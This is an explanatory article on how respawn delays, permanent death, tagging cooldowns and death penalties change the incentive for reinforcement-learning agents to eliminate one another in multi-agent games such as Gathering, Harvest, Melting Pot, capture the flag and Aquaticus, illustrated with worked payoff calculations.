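# How respawn rules, permanent death and death penalties change elimination in multi-agent games

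## What a player loses by dying and gains by removing an opponent

Many multiplayer games let one player eliminate another, which is called tagging, killing or zapping depending on the game. Under different rules, the eliminated player may sit out for a few seconds, start again from a home base, drop everything it was carrying, or stay out for the rest of the game. Game studios choose among these rules mostly to make the game fun. For researchers who train AI agents in games, the choice matters because it determines what an agent can lose or gain in a fight, and agents learn from both.

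Gathering is one of a handful of games that recur in this research. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two players collect apples on a small grid. Each has a beam, and two hits from it remove the other player from the game for a fixed number of steps.

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) presents an environment modelled on massively multiplayer online games, with up to 128 agents on one generated map. The agents forage for food and water and can attack one another, and an agent that dies does not come back.

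Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams play for five minutes, and the team that carries the other's flag back to its own base more times wins. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay.

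In commercial battle royale games, many players start on one map, and the last player or team alive usually wins. Players take damage outside a safe zone that shrinks during the match. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) rebuilt this mechanic for research.

### Learning in a shared world

The agents in these studies learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *Learning to Play* (2026) sets out the standard terms. An agent acts in an environment, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the function that turns what it observes into actions, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one complete game, which in Gathering lasts 1,000 steps.

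A learner gives less weight to distant rewards by multiplying each reward by a discount factor, γ, once for every step until it arrives. At γ = 0.99, the default in Gathering, an apple worth 1 now is worth 0.37 if it comes 100 steps later and almost nothing after 1,000. Receiving an apple on every step forever is worth only 100, since the sum is 1/(1 − γ). Such a learner therefore loses almost as much from being removed for 500 steps as from being removed permanently.

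When several agents share a world, each one commonly trains on its own reward alone. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines each agent's goal as maximizing its own discounted sum of rewards, with no term for the other agents' rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that an agent can treat the others as part of the environment and learn as if it were alone. Leibo and colleagues trained the players of Gathering this way. An agent in this set-up has no built-in preference for attacking, but it learns to attack if, in its experience, attacks tend to lead to more reward.

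Suppose two agents, Red and Blue, share a field that yields one apple per step. Either could pick every apple alone, but together they average half an apple each per step. Each also has a beam that removes the other for 20 steps. If Red hits Blue, Red picks 20 apples in that time instead of 10, and Blue picks none instead of 10. The hit itself earns nothing. If Red spends four steps aiming and picks no apples during them, it loses the 2 apples it would have picked on average.

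### When a fight pays

Whether Red should start the fight depends on a few quantities. The cost of dying, C, is all the future reward a player loses through elimination: 10 apples here. The removal benefit, B, is the extra future reward a survivor gets because an opponent is absent, also 10. The direct gain, L, is whatever the rules hand the eliminator at once, such as stolen food, dropped items or points for the kill, and on this field it is zero. The win probability, p, is the chance that the player who starts the fight wins it. With F for the reward forgone while fighting, starting a fight pays on average when

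p(B + L) > (1 − p)C + F

On the left is what winning brings, weighted by the chance of winning. On the right is what losing costs, weighted by the chance of losing, plus the time spent, which the attacker gives up either way. Solving for p gives the odds an attacker needs:

p > (C + F) / (B + L + C)

For Red that is 12/20, so Red should attack only with a better than 60 per cent chance of winning. (Some fights end with both players walking away. Those cost F and bring in nothing, so they push the bar up a little.)

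Training moves agents towards the behaviour this sum favours without their calculating it, but only after enough attacks have succeeded for them to learn from. That can take a while. Leibo and colleagues point out that tagging requires good aim at a moving target, whereas picking apples hardly depends on the other player. Early in training, p is therefore low for every agent.

C is the easiest term to misread, because it includes the future reward an agent forgoes by dying as well as the "death penalty" listed in an environment's settings. In MAgent Battle, a grid battle between two large teams, an agent by default loses 0.1 for dying and gains 5 for a kill, according to *SCoUT* (2026). A dead agent also forgoes the 5 it would have gained from each later kill, and for a capable fighter with most of the match ahead, this forgone reward makes up most of C. The same settings deduct 0.1 for each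 attack, which belongs in F.

B is positive only when resources are scarce. If apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, Red would gain nothing from Blue's absence, however long it lasted. B also depends on how many players share the gain. If n equal players split a fixed supply and one is eliminated, each survivor's share rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1), a gain of 1/(n(n − 1)), while the eliminated player loses 1/n. B is therefore only C/(n − 1). With two players, B equals C, so a slightly better than even chance of winning is enough to justify an attack if the attacker loses little from the fight itself. With five players, the attacker needs an 80 per cent chance, because it takes all the risk while the three bystanders get most of the benefit. This arithmetic assumes that every player competes with every other. On a large map, n should count only the players within reach of the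 same food.

In the Predator-Prey games of *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 50 small multi-agent games, predators can eat one another but get no reward for it. The only reason to do it is to remove a competitor for the prey, so the gain from removing an opponent is separate from any reward for the kill itself. That gain can even be negative. On one map, the predators hold a chokepoint together, and eating a fellow predator opens a gap through which prey escape.

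L can also be negative. In the Survivor task of *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), killing brings a small loss, but agents may still gain by killing rivals first and then monopolising the food. More often L and B have the same sign. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, describe combat as a way to "pilfer other agents' resources and cull the competition", where the stolen resources are L and the reduced competition is B.

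### What each rule moves

Designers usually set several of these rules at once. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a benchmark of five-a-side team fights where dead agents return in waves every 5 ticks (a tick is one time step) and enemies can neither see nor target them for their first 3 ticks back. Each kill scores a point, or two if the victim dies in the strip at its own team's end, and the first team to 20 points wins. With waits this short, absence contributes little to C or B. Both come mostly from the points, since each point for the killer's team sets the victim's team back by the same amount. Matches still open after 300 ticks are draws, so a team can't win by taking the lead and hiding.

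In Allelopathic Harvest, a berry-growing game in Melting Pot 2.0, a player zapped twice in quick succession sits out for 25 steps and loses 10 points, the value of five of its favourite berries. The attacker is affected by the victim's absence but not by the lost points. Territory, from the same collection, removes zapped players permanently and makes their walls unclaimed again, which leaves more walls for fewer players to claim.

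What a player gains by removing an opponent also depends on the termination rule, which determines when the episode ends. *Battlesnake Challenge* (2020) gives the last snake alive a reward of 1, deducts 1 from a snake that dies, and adds 0.002 for each turn survived. The final bonus is therefore worth 500 turns of survival, and each rival's death brings a snake closer to it. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), the episode normally runs until all the agents are dead, and there is no separate reward for outliving the others. Fanti draws the same distinction and says that if agents earn reward only for time alive and play continues until the last one dies, attacking has no significant advantage while the safe zone is still large.

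| Rule | Example | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Respawn delay | 200 steps in Predator-Prey | A longer delay raises C and B together |
| Place of return | Own base in capture the flag | A longer way back raises C and B, like extra delay |
| Permanent death | Territory | C becomes all the reward the player still had to come; B lasts to the end of the episode |
| Refill (a new player replaces the dead one) | Neural MMO | B falls towards zero; C stays |
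| Items destroyed at death | A carried stock that vanishes | C rises |
| Items left for others | Inventory scattered on the ground in Fanti's environment | C rises, and so does L if the killer gets there first |
| Points for a kill | 5 in MAgent Battle | L rises; so does C, because the dead cannot score |
| Points lost for dying | 10 in Allelopathic Harvest | C rises |
| Match ends with one player left | Battlesnake | B rises, and C too, since the dead cannot win |
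| Match ends when all are dead | The open-world environment | B is only what a rival's absence frees up |
| Smaller safe zone | Battle royale | B rises as room runs short; C falls with the survival time left |
| Spawn protection | 3 ticks in MARL-BattleGrounds | Mainly p, which drops to zero against players who have just returned |

### Why harsher death need not mean fewer attacks

In several rows of the table, C and B move in the same direction, so players don't necessarily fight less when they lose more by dying. The example below returns to the apple field under different rules, with F fixed at 2 apples and one point worth one apple.

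| Rule on the apple field | C | B | L | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal for 20 steps | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Removal for 200 steps | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 20 steps, and the loser forfeits 10 points | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 20 steps, and the loser's 10 points go to the winner | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 steps, but a newcomer takes the loser's place at once | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 (never pays) |

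A player loses more by dying under the second, third and fourth rules than under the first, but only the third makes attacking less attractive. A tenfold delay lowers the bar for attacking, because the gain from removing an opponent grows along with the risk, and the fixed loss from aiming becomes small by comparison. Discounting weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. At γ = 0.99, a 200-step absence is worth about 43 apples instead of 100, and the bar is about 0.52. The direction agrees with what Leibo and colleagues saw in Gathering, where agents used the beam more when removal lasted longer. There is some evidence that a penalty has the opposite effect when no other player gains from it. *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for two teams, reports that a reward of −1 for losing a match often made agents avoid combat altogether. Its designers responded by counting exact ties at the time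 limit as defeats for the learning team. The −1 penalty applies to losing a match, not to a single death, so it is only loosely comparable.

All these figures rest on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that Red can have peace by declining to fight. Leibo and colleagues separate two motives for aggression in Gathering: greed, the temptation to take out a rival and keep all the apples, and fear, the danger that the rival does it first. The condition above captures greed. For fear, suppose that Blue will certainly attack if Red does not, that whoever strikes first wins with probability p, and that L is zero. Striking first is worth pB − (1 − p)C to Red, and waiting is worth (1 − p)B − pC. F drops out, because there is a fight either way. The difference is

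(2p − 1)(B + C)

which is positive whenever striking first gives better than even odds. It also grows with C alone. So the 10-point forfeit, which at p = 0.6 is enough to keep Red from attacking a peaceful Blue, raises the value of shooting first at a hostile one from 4 apples to 6.

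## How long an eliminated player stays out

Under the simplest death rule, an eliminated player leaves the map and returns after a fixed number of steps. Leibo and colleagues varied this delay in Gathering, and their result is still the main evidence on how a respawn delay affects aggression between learning agents.

### The Gathering experiment

The relevant settings of the game are the fixed number of steps an apple takes to grow back after a player picks it, and how long a player is removed (N_tagged in Leibo and colleagues' notation) after two hits from the beam. A long regrowth time makes food scarce. Each apple is worth 1 point and tagging earns nothing, so an attacker can gain only the other player's share of the apples.

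Both players were deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of each available action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. A player could step in four directions, turn left or right, fire, or stand still. Its view covered 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. Each player acted at random at the start of training, and the share of random actions fell steadily to one in ten. Leibo and colleagues trained players for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, under different combinations of regrowth time and removal time.

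The measure of aggression was the number of times the players fired, divided by the number of steps on which both were in the game. Without the division, long removals would make a pair look peaceful only because the two players spent less time together.

Agents trained with scarce apples or long removals became highly aggressive, firing their beams more than agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always increased.

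The measure may somewhat exaggerate the effect of removal time. If it counts shots that a player fires while its rival is away, a longer removal raises the measured rate even when neither player has become more aggressive. One random action in eight is a shot, so at the final exploration rate a lone player fires at random about once every 80 steps. However, Leibo and colleagues found separate evidence that the aggression was real by matching the trained agents against one another and comparing their scores (discussed below).

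The paper calls removal time the "conflict cost" because a longer removal makes losing a fight worse. Agents nevertheless fought more when removal was longer. This seems odd under that definition, but it makes more sense once removal time is also counted as a reward for the winner.

### Why a longer delay can make attacking pay

Suppose two players share a field that grows G apples per step, and removal lasts T steps. While both are present, each picks G/2 apples per step on average. After a successful attack the winner picks all G for T steps, so it gains TG/2 and the loser misses out on TG/2. The removal benefit B and the cost of dying C are therefore the same number. With p for the attacker's win probability and F for the apples it forgoes while aiming, the average net gain from attacking a peaceful opponent is

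p(TG/2) − (1 − p)(TG/2) − F = (2p − 1)TG/2 − F

When the fighters are evenly matched, p is 0.5 and the attacker loses F on average, regardless of T. When they are not, each extra step of removal raises the expected value of attacking if the attacker has better than even odds, and lowers it if the odds are worse. In Gathering, the player that fires first probably has better than even odds, because it can land one of the two hits it needs before the other player responds.

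In a field that grows 0.2 apples per step, an attacker that aims for five steps forgoes 0.1 apples in each, so F is 0.5. If it wins 70 per cent of its fights, its average net gain is 0.04T − 0.5 apples, which is positive once T exceeds 12.5. The attacker loses 0.1 apples on average when a removal lasts 10 steps, but gains 0.5 at 25 steps and 7.5 at 200. An attacker that wins only 55 per cent of its fights needs a removal of more than 50 steps for a positive average gain.

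A longer respawn delay also strengthens the incentive to attack out of fear. If a rival is certain to attack, striking first is worth (2p − 1)(B + C) more than waiting. On this field that equals (2p − 1)TG, so doubling the delay doubles the advantage of striking first.

A longer delay also saves the attacker work. To keep the field to itself, an attacker has to hit its rival each time the rival returns. If every hit takes five steps, the attacker spends a sixth of its time on this when removal lasts 25 steps, and about a fortieth when removal lasts 200.

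### Scarce and plentiful apples

The calculations so far assume that one player can pick every apple that grows. In the table below, each player can instead pick at most one apple every two steps, removal lasts 25 steps, and aiming takes five.

| Apples grown per step | B | C | F | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 10 | 2 | 0.96 |
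| 1.0 or more | 0 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.20 (never pays) |

When apples grow back at up to 0.5 per step, a lone survivor can eat everything its rival would have eaten. Above that rate it can't keep up, so B shrinks while C keeps rising. At 1 apple per step, both players already pick as fast as they can, so neither gains from the other's absence. Leibo and colleagues observed the same limit in training. Where apples grew back fastest, even the agents that gave the most weight to the future did not learn to attack.

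The top two rows have the same bar, so the table doesn't explain why agents would become more aggressive as food gets even scarcer. A likely reason is that F falls by more than the table allows for. When apples take a long time to grow back, the field is often bare, and a player loses nothing by aiming while it waits. A picture of the game in the paper shows one player pointing its beam at the spot where the apples reappear.

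### What each player earns from peace and from fighting

Leibo and colleagues also tested whether aggression benefited each player individually while harming the pair. They took peaceful agents from the settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive agents from the settings with scarce apples and long removals. They played these agents against each other in every pairing, one episode at a time, until the average scores settled. This gave a two-by-two table of payoffs for each combination of regrowth and removal time.

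They classed such a table as a social dilemma if it met four conditions:

- Two peaceful players do better than two aggressive ones.
- A peaceful player does better against another peaceful player than against an attacker.
- Two peaceful players together collect more than an attacker and its victim do.
- Either greed or fear gives a player a reason to attack. Greed is present if attacking a peaceful player pays better than mutual peace, and fear is present if fighting back pays better than submitting.

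Some combinations failed these tests, and most of those that passed were prisoner's dilemmas, which involve both greed and fear. Fighting back helps because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a player that never fires gets none.

The next table shows the same four pairings in the field with 0.2 apples per step, over a 1,000-step episode. These figures are calculated, not Leibo and colleagues' measurements. In the calculation, an attacker takes five steps to hit a peaceful player and never misses, and when two attackers fight, each wins half the time.

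| Removal time | Both peaceful | Attacker facing a peaceful player | Peaceful player facing an attacker | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 steps | 100 | 167 | 17 | 83 |
| 200 steps | 100 | 195 | 2 | 98 |

When an eliminated player stays out for 5 steps, an attacker spends as long aiming as it then spends alone, and it earns no more than it would in peace. At 25 steps, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 200 steps, the temptation to attack is stronger and a peaceful victim gets almost nothing, but two attackers lose very little by fighting because they spend so little of the episode aiming. The term "conflict cost" fits what removal does to the loser of one fight, but it is misleading for the pair as a whole, which loses less from conflict when removal is long.

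### How far ahead the agents look

Discounting limits how much a long delay can matter. With discount factor γ, an absence of T steps counts as

(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

steps of undiscounted play. At γ = 0.99, a removal of 25 steps counts as 22.2 steps, a removal of 500 steps as 99.3, and permanent removal as 100. Making the delay twenty times longer, from 25 to 500 steps, therefore multiplies its weight by only about four and a half.

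With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a removal of 25 steps counts as 9.3 undiscounted steps, and permanent removal counts as 10. The attacker that wins 70 per cent of its fights needs a removal worth more than 12.5 undiscounted steps for aiming to be worthwhile, so no delay is long enough at this discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a delay of about 14 steps is enough.

This agrees with a result from Leibo and colleagues, who varied the agents instead of the game. Agents with a higher discount factor became aggressive more readily. The researchers explain that tagging brings a reward only later, when the attacker collects apples without interference.

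Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where tagging is harder to learn than picking apples. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earn more if both are close to the prey when one of them catches it. Hunting together is the harder skill in that game. Greater capacity therefore seems to help agents learn whichever behaviour is more difficult.

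The third change was to enlarge the store of recent experience from which each agent learns. Agents in Gathering became less aggressive when it grew from 100,000 steps to a million. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the other player helps an agent with dodging more than with aiming. A larger network probably raises p, and a larger store probably lowers it. Since T multiplies (2p − 1), the same change in delay could have a large effect on one kind of learner and none on another.

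Longer removals raise both B and C, so the experiment can't show whether agents trained with them attacked because winning was worth more or because they had more to lose by being hit first. Separating these motives would take a rule that changes only B or only C. Gathering also had only two players. In a larger group, the attacker shares the benefit of a removal with every other survivor, so the incentive to attack is weaker than calculated here.

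### When removing players protects the food supply

In Gathering, apples grow back at the same rate no matter who is on the field. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which overeating destroys the supply. The chance that an empty site regrows an apple on each step depends on how many apples remain close by: 0.1 for more than four, 0.05 for three or four, 0.01 for one or two, and zero for none. Once players strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the episode ends.

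One hit from a "time-out beam" removes a player for 25 steps. As in Gathering, neither player gains or loses points from the hit itself, and the default γ is 0.99.

Perolat and colleagues describe three phases of training. In the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and the agents found no benefit in tagging and quickly stopped. They were also getting better at finding apples, and in the second phase they became so efficient that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they were moving at random.

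The third phase began around episode 1,500. Agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, which left more apples for themselves. They gradually began to do this when apples were more plentiful too. Players spent more time removed, but the total harvest recovered to slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted for the whole episode. With fewer players harvesting at any moment, the patches had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

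The two-player formula doesn't apply to this game, because the food flow G depends on who is present. The apples an absent player would have eaten make other apples grow faster. An empty site with five apples around it refills ten times as fast as a site with two. The survivors can therefore gain more than the missing player would have eaten, so a removal of only 25 steps may benefit them considerably.

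More fighting can leave the group worse off. Perolat and colleagues compared the returns of players that tagged with those of players that did not, for every mix of the two. Late in training, players earned higher returns by tagging whatever the others did, so self-interest leads to a group in which everyone tags. But the average return was highest when seven of the players did not tag. Early in training, by contrast, every player did worse whenever one of the others stopped tagging.

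In another version of the experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove the others out and harvested its territory without exhausting it. The others generally used up the apples elsewhere, and the agent that could fire collected more than they did. When all the agents could fire, inequality depended on the map's walls. Where walls formed regions with a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of the apples for a long time. On maps with more entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn gained no such advantage.

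*Gossip Agents* (2026) describes the same sequence in Harvest, a later version of this game. The agents explore, overharvest until returns collapse, and then use the beam to keep some of the group out of play. The paper attributes the recovery in returns to this exclusion rather than to voluntary restraint.

Current language models have trouble with the same dilemma. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in a variant with hidden rules about which apples are worth most and which regrow fastest. Each team consisted of five copies of one model, and every team eventually exhausted the apples. One cooperative agent in a mixed team could not prevent this either. The models had five trials of up to 400 steps on each map and carried notes from one trial to the next. Perolat and colleagues' agents, which learned by a much slower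 method, needed about 1,500 episodes before they began to recover.

### Timed and permanent removal in Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) collected several games of this kind into one test suite, the forerunner of Melting Pot 2.0. Removal times differ widely between games. The table below lists three games from the 2021 suite and Predator-Prey from Melting Pot 2.0. The benchmark agents in the 2021 paper all trained with γ = 0.99, so the last column shows roughly how long each absence is for such an agent.

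| Game | Time out of play | Discounted steps at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 50 steps | 39.5 |
| Games "in the Matrix" | 200 steps | 86.6 |
| Predator-Prey | 200 steps | 86.6 |
| Territory | Rest of the episode | Up to 100 |

For an agent like this, a 200-step removal does most of the harm that permanent removal would. The gap between Clean Up and Predator-Prey matters more to it than the gap between Predator-Prey and Territory. Permanent removal also matters less near the end of an episode. A player removed 50 steps before the end loses the same amount of time in Territory as in Clean Up.

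In the games "in the Matrix", players gather tokens that stand for the moves of a simple game such as rock, paper, scissors. When one player hits another with its beam, the tokens each has collected determine their payoffs. The player with the lower payoff leaves for 200 steps and loses its tokens, while the winner usually keeps its own. Because the episode lasts 1,000 steps, play tends to fall into about four rounds, with many players returning at around the same time. If the payoffs are equal, the player that was hit leaves, so the attacker always wins a tie, and the long delay increases this advantage of striking first.

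In Clean Up, the value of removing a player depends on what that player was doing. Seven players pick apples in an orchard, and the apples stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. Removing a player that only picks apples means more for the rest, but removing one that cleans the river may leave everyone, including the attacker, with fewer apples for the next 50 steps. A longer delay before the player returns makes it more attractive to remove a picker and less attractive to remove a cleaner.

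Agapiou and colleagues include Daycare, a game without shooting where one player's absence always hurts the player who stays. One player is a child that leaves the game for 100 steps if it goes 200 steps without eating. The other is a parent that earns nothing until the child comes back. The parent therefore has a reason to feed the child, and a longer absence would strengthen that reason.

Allelopathic Harvest, the berry game from the previous section, warns players before removing them. The first hit freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If a second hit lands within 50 steps, the player loses points and is removed for 25 steps. The victim can therefore be out of action for up to 50 steps, twice the removal time. A frozen player can't dodge, so an attacker that lands the first hit has a good chance of landing the second.

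For Territory, where removal is permanent, Agapiou and colleagues built a test in which one of five players does nothing. The others can easily remove it and split its share of the walls. The researchers warn that this gain may upset an unspoken truce, especially if some players take more than others or if the borders shift from where they were in training. They expect the effect to be minimal on a more open map with nine players.

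### Gathering with programs written by language models

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) rebuilt Gathering for ten players on a larger map. Two hits remove a player for 25 steps, and apples also take 25 steps to grow back. A program controls all ten players, so they do not learn by trial and error. A language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes the program and revises it three times based on how well it did.

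In one condition the model received only the average reward per player. In the other it also received measures of efficiency, equality, how long the apples lasted, and how much of the time players were in the game. Gallego published sample programs from both. The one written from reward alone gave each player a strip of the map, but it also made players fire if they could finish off an opponent, chase wounded opponents within eight squares, and shoot at anyone who came within two. The program written with the additional measures assigned each player the squares it could reach first, and no player ever fired.

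The peaceful program makes sense here however long removal lasts, because all ten players run the same code and the model's goal is to raise their average reward. Any apples one copy gains by removing another are lost by the other copy, so the only net effect is the time lost to aiming. The combat rules were wasteful but apparently made little difference to the harvest, since Gemini's programs collected an average of 4.58 apples per step with reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures. The map has about 120 apple sites that each refill after 25 steps, which limits the harvest to around 4.8 apples per step, so fighting could have added very little.

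Like Perolat and colleagues, Gallego kept the removal time at 25 steps throughout, so neither study tests the effect of delay that Leibo and colleagues reported. Such a test should now be much faster to run. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote a set of games, most from Melting Pot 2.0, to run on graphics processors, and they report training at least 50 times faster than with the original versions.

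## Where an eliminated player returns: bases, capture the flag and spawn protection

In many games an eliminated player respawns within seconds, but at its own base rather than where it died. It then has to travel back, and in capture the flag it also loses any flag it was carrying. The penalty for dying, C, therefore depends on where the player was and what it was doing, as well as on the length of the delay.

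### The same delay for a carrier and a defender

Suppose two bases are 20 steps apart. A player takes 20 steps to reach the enemy flag and 20 to bring it home, so an unopposed player scores every 40 steps. A tagged player reappears at its own base after 10 steps, and any flag it was carrying returns immediately to the enemy base. A player k steps into its trip needs 40 − k more steps to score. If it is tagged, it needs 50, which is the 10-step wait plus a new 40-step trip, so the tag delays it by 10 + k steps.

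| Player tagged | Waiting | Progress lost | Total setback | In captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle defender at its own base | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.25 at most |
| Raider reaching the enemy flag | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Carrier one step from scoring | 10 | 39 | 49 | 1.2 |

The defender's 10-step setback is an upper limit, because it assumes the defender would have spent those steps on a raid. If the defender would otherwise have stood still, its team loses something only if a raider arrives while it is away. Doubling the delay to 20 steps doubles the defender's setback but raises the carrier's by only about a fifth, from 49 steps to 59.

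Only the difference between the two scores matters, so whatever one team loses from a tag is a removal benefit, B, to the other. Tagging a flag carrier can be worth two captures. Under the usual rules, a team can't score while its own flag is missing, so if each team holds the other's flag, a tag that returns one flag prevents one capture and makes the other possible.

### Tags in DeepMind's Quake III games

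In the Quake III games that Jaderberg and colleagues used, a dropped flag stays on the ground until a player touches it. It returns to base at once if that player is from the flag's own team, while an opponent picks it up. Under these rules, a carrier tagged one step from home in the example reappears 10 steps later almost beside the flag. Unless a player from the flag's team reaches it first, the carrier can score on step 12 instead of step 1, losing 11 steps instead of 49. The tagger may be too far away to get there first, because players tag from a distance.

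The original game awards points for individual events, and Jaderberg and colleagues used them as rewards for some of their comparison agents:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Capturing the flag | 6 |
| A teammate capturing the flag | 5 |
| Tagging an opponent who has the flag | 2 |
| Tagging any other opponent | 1 |
| Picking up the enemy flag, or returning one's own | 1 |
| Being tagged, with or without the flag | 0 |

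A player loses no points for being tagged, so C is only the points the player can no longer earn. In the table, a tag on a carrier is worth twice as much as any other tag. In the worked example, the carrier's setback is almost five times the defender's.

The strongest agents used reward weights that changed during training instead of these fixed points. The weights started with a penalty for being tagged and a reward for tagging, scaled by a random factor between 0.1 and 10. In a population of 30, weaker agents periodically copied the networks and reward weights of stronger ones, and occasionally a copied weight went up or down by 20 per cent. By the end, the weight on tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture had both doubled, while the weight on picking up the flag had shrunk.

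Winning agents spread their weights, so the doubling suggests that tags helped agents win matches. The larger reward for a tag may also make up for the agents' short horizon, which reduced the value they gave to the tag's later benefits. They acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a capture ten seconds after a tag counted for only 22 per cent of its value.

A team can win at capture the flag without tagging more often than its opponents. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes agents with a built-in reaction delay of 267 milliseconds. These agents tagged about as often as human players but did more with the flags, and strong human players won only 21 per cent of games against them.

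### Robots that have to drive home

Aquaticus, a capture-the-flag competition for robot boats, has no respawn timer. Jimenez Leudo, Braun and colleagues, in *A Hybrid Dynamical System Formulation of Capture-the-Flag Games*, set out its rules for a mathematical model:

- A robot can tag an opponent within a set radius, but only while both are in the tagger's half of the field.
- The tagged robot can do nothing but go home until it reaches its own flag base. Any flag it carried returns at once.
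- A robot that leaves the field has to go home in the same way.
- After a tag, the tagger can't tag anyone else for a fixed time.

A tagged robot is out for as long as it takes to get home, which depends on where it was tagged. The field is 160 metres long and the flags are 120 metres apart. *Pyquaticus* (Crowley, Long and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator for the game, counts a robot as home when it comes within 10 metres of its flag. The simulator settings for the MCTF Competition, a contest for software agents that play this game, limit robots to 1.5 metres per second. At that speed, a robot tagged just across the midline gets home in about 33 seconds, and one tagged at the enemy flag takes about 73. Getting back to the enemy flag takes as long again, so a robot tagged there loses nearly two and a half minutes of a ten-minute game.

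A defender in its own half can't be tagged at all. Only raiders face this cost, and it grows with every metre they advance.

The competition also has a setting that teleports tagged robots home. The organisers suggest using it to speed up training, but they switch it off for the contest. An agent trained with teleporting never has to drive home after being tagged, so it may learn to take more risks in the enemy half than it should under the contest rules.

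### Why a cooldown lowers B and leaves C alone

A tagging cooldown is the time a player must wait after a tag before tagging again. The victim loses the same position, flag and time returning home whether the cooldown is 0 seconds or 30, but during the cooldown the tagger's team has one fewer defender who can stop the next raider. Because that loss follows only a successful tag, it belongs in B rather than F, which an attacker incurs whether it wins or loses.

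Suppose stopping a raider is worth half a capture to the defending team. If there is a 40 per cent chance that a second raider scores during the cooldown when the defender could otherwise have stopped it, the expected loss is 0.4 captures, and B, the net value of tagging the first raider, falls from 0.5 to 0.1. At 60 per cent, B is negative, so the defender should let the first raider pass and save its tag.

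Without a cooldown, an Aquaticus defender would have little reason to hold back, because nobody can tag it in its own half. The cooldown forces it to choose a target, which also gives the raiding team a reason to send a decoy. A 30-second cooldown gives a second raider at top speed time to cover 45 of the 50 metres from the edge of the flag area to the midline. The competition's simulator defaults to 10 seconds, enough for only 15 metres.

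Decoys need to keep their distance from other raiders, however. Jimenez Leudo and colleagues note that one robot in their model can tag several opponents at once, so a defender that tags two raiders travelling close together may have only one cooldown. If two defenders tag the same raider at once, both lose the ability to tag.

Crowley and colleagues tested these rules with real boats on the Charles River, using a 30-second cooldown. One team ran a network trained to imitate human players from 50 two-a-side games they had recorded in the simulator. The other ran a hand-written program that attacked aggressively. The network had learned from the human games to lure both opponents forward, tag them with one boat and send the other around for the flag. At the competition's top speed, a boat tagged at the midline needs more than a minute to go home and come back, so a lone defender has time to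 tag two opponents in turn.

The network won 99 of 100 games in simulation, but on the river it won one, drew one and lost one. Over those three games it made 17 tags to its opponent's 3, and each side made 5 captures. The results were worse on the river partly because the current sometimes pushed the network's boats out of bounds, and each time they had to return to base as if tagged. In the simulator that produced the human examples, boats had bounced off the edge. Crowley and colleagues also blame wind and an inaccurate model of the boats, and three games are too few to show how much each cause mattered.

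The MCTF Competition's main score also excludes tags, which are used only to break ties. The score is the difference in captures minus a deduction for collisions.

### DodgeBall with and without a way back

Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, built an arena in which teams throw balls at each other. *ML-Agents plays DodgeBall* (Berges, 2021) describes agents trained there on two games with different death rules.

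| | Elimination | Capture the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a hit | The second hit puts a player out of the round | The player drops any flag, can't act for ten seconds, then returns to base |
| How a team wins | By eliminating every opponent | By bringing the enemy flag home |
| Reward for a hit | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Team reward for winning | 1, plus up to 1 for speed | 2 |
| Team reward for losing | −1 | −1 |

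In Elimination, every hit brings a team closer to winning, and the second hit on a player leaves the other team with one fewer player for the rest of the round. In capture the flag, a hit sets an opponent back by ten seconds and some distance, and how much that helps depends on the state of the flags.

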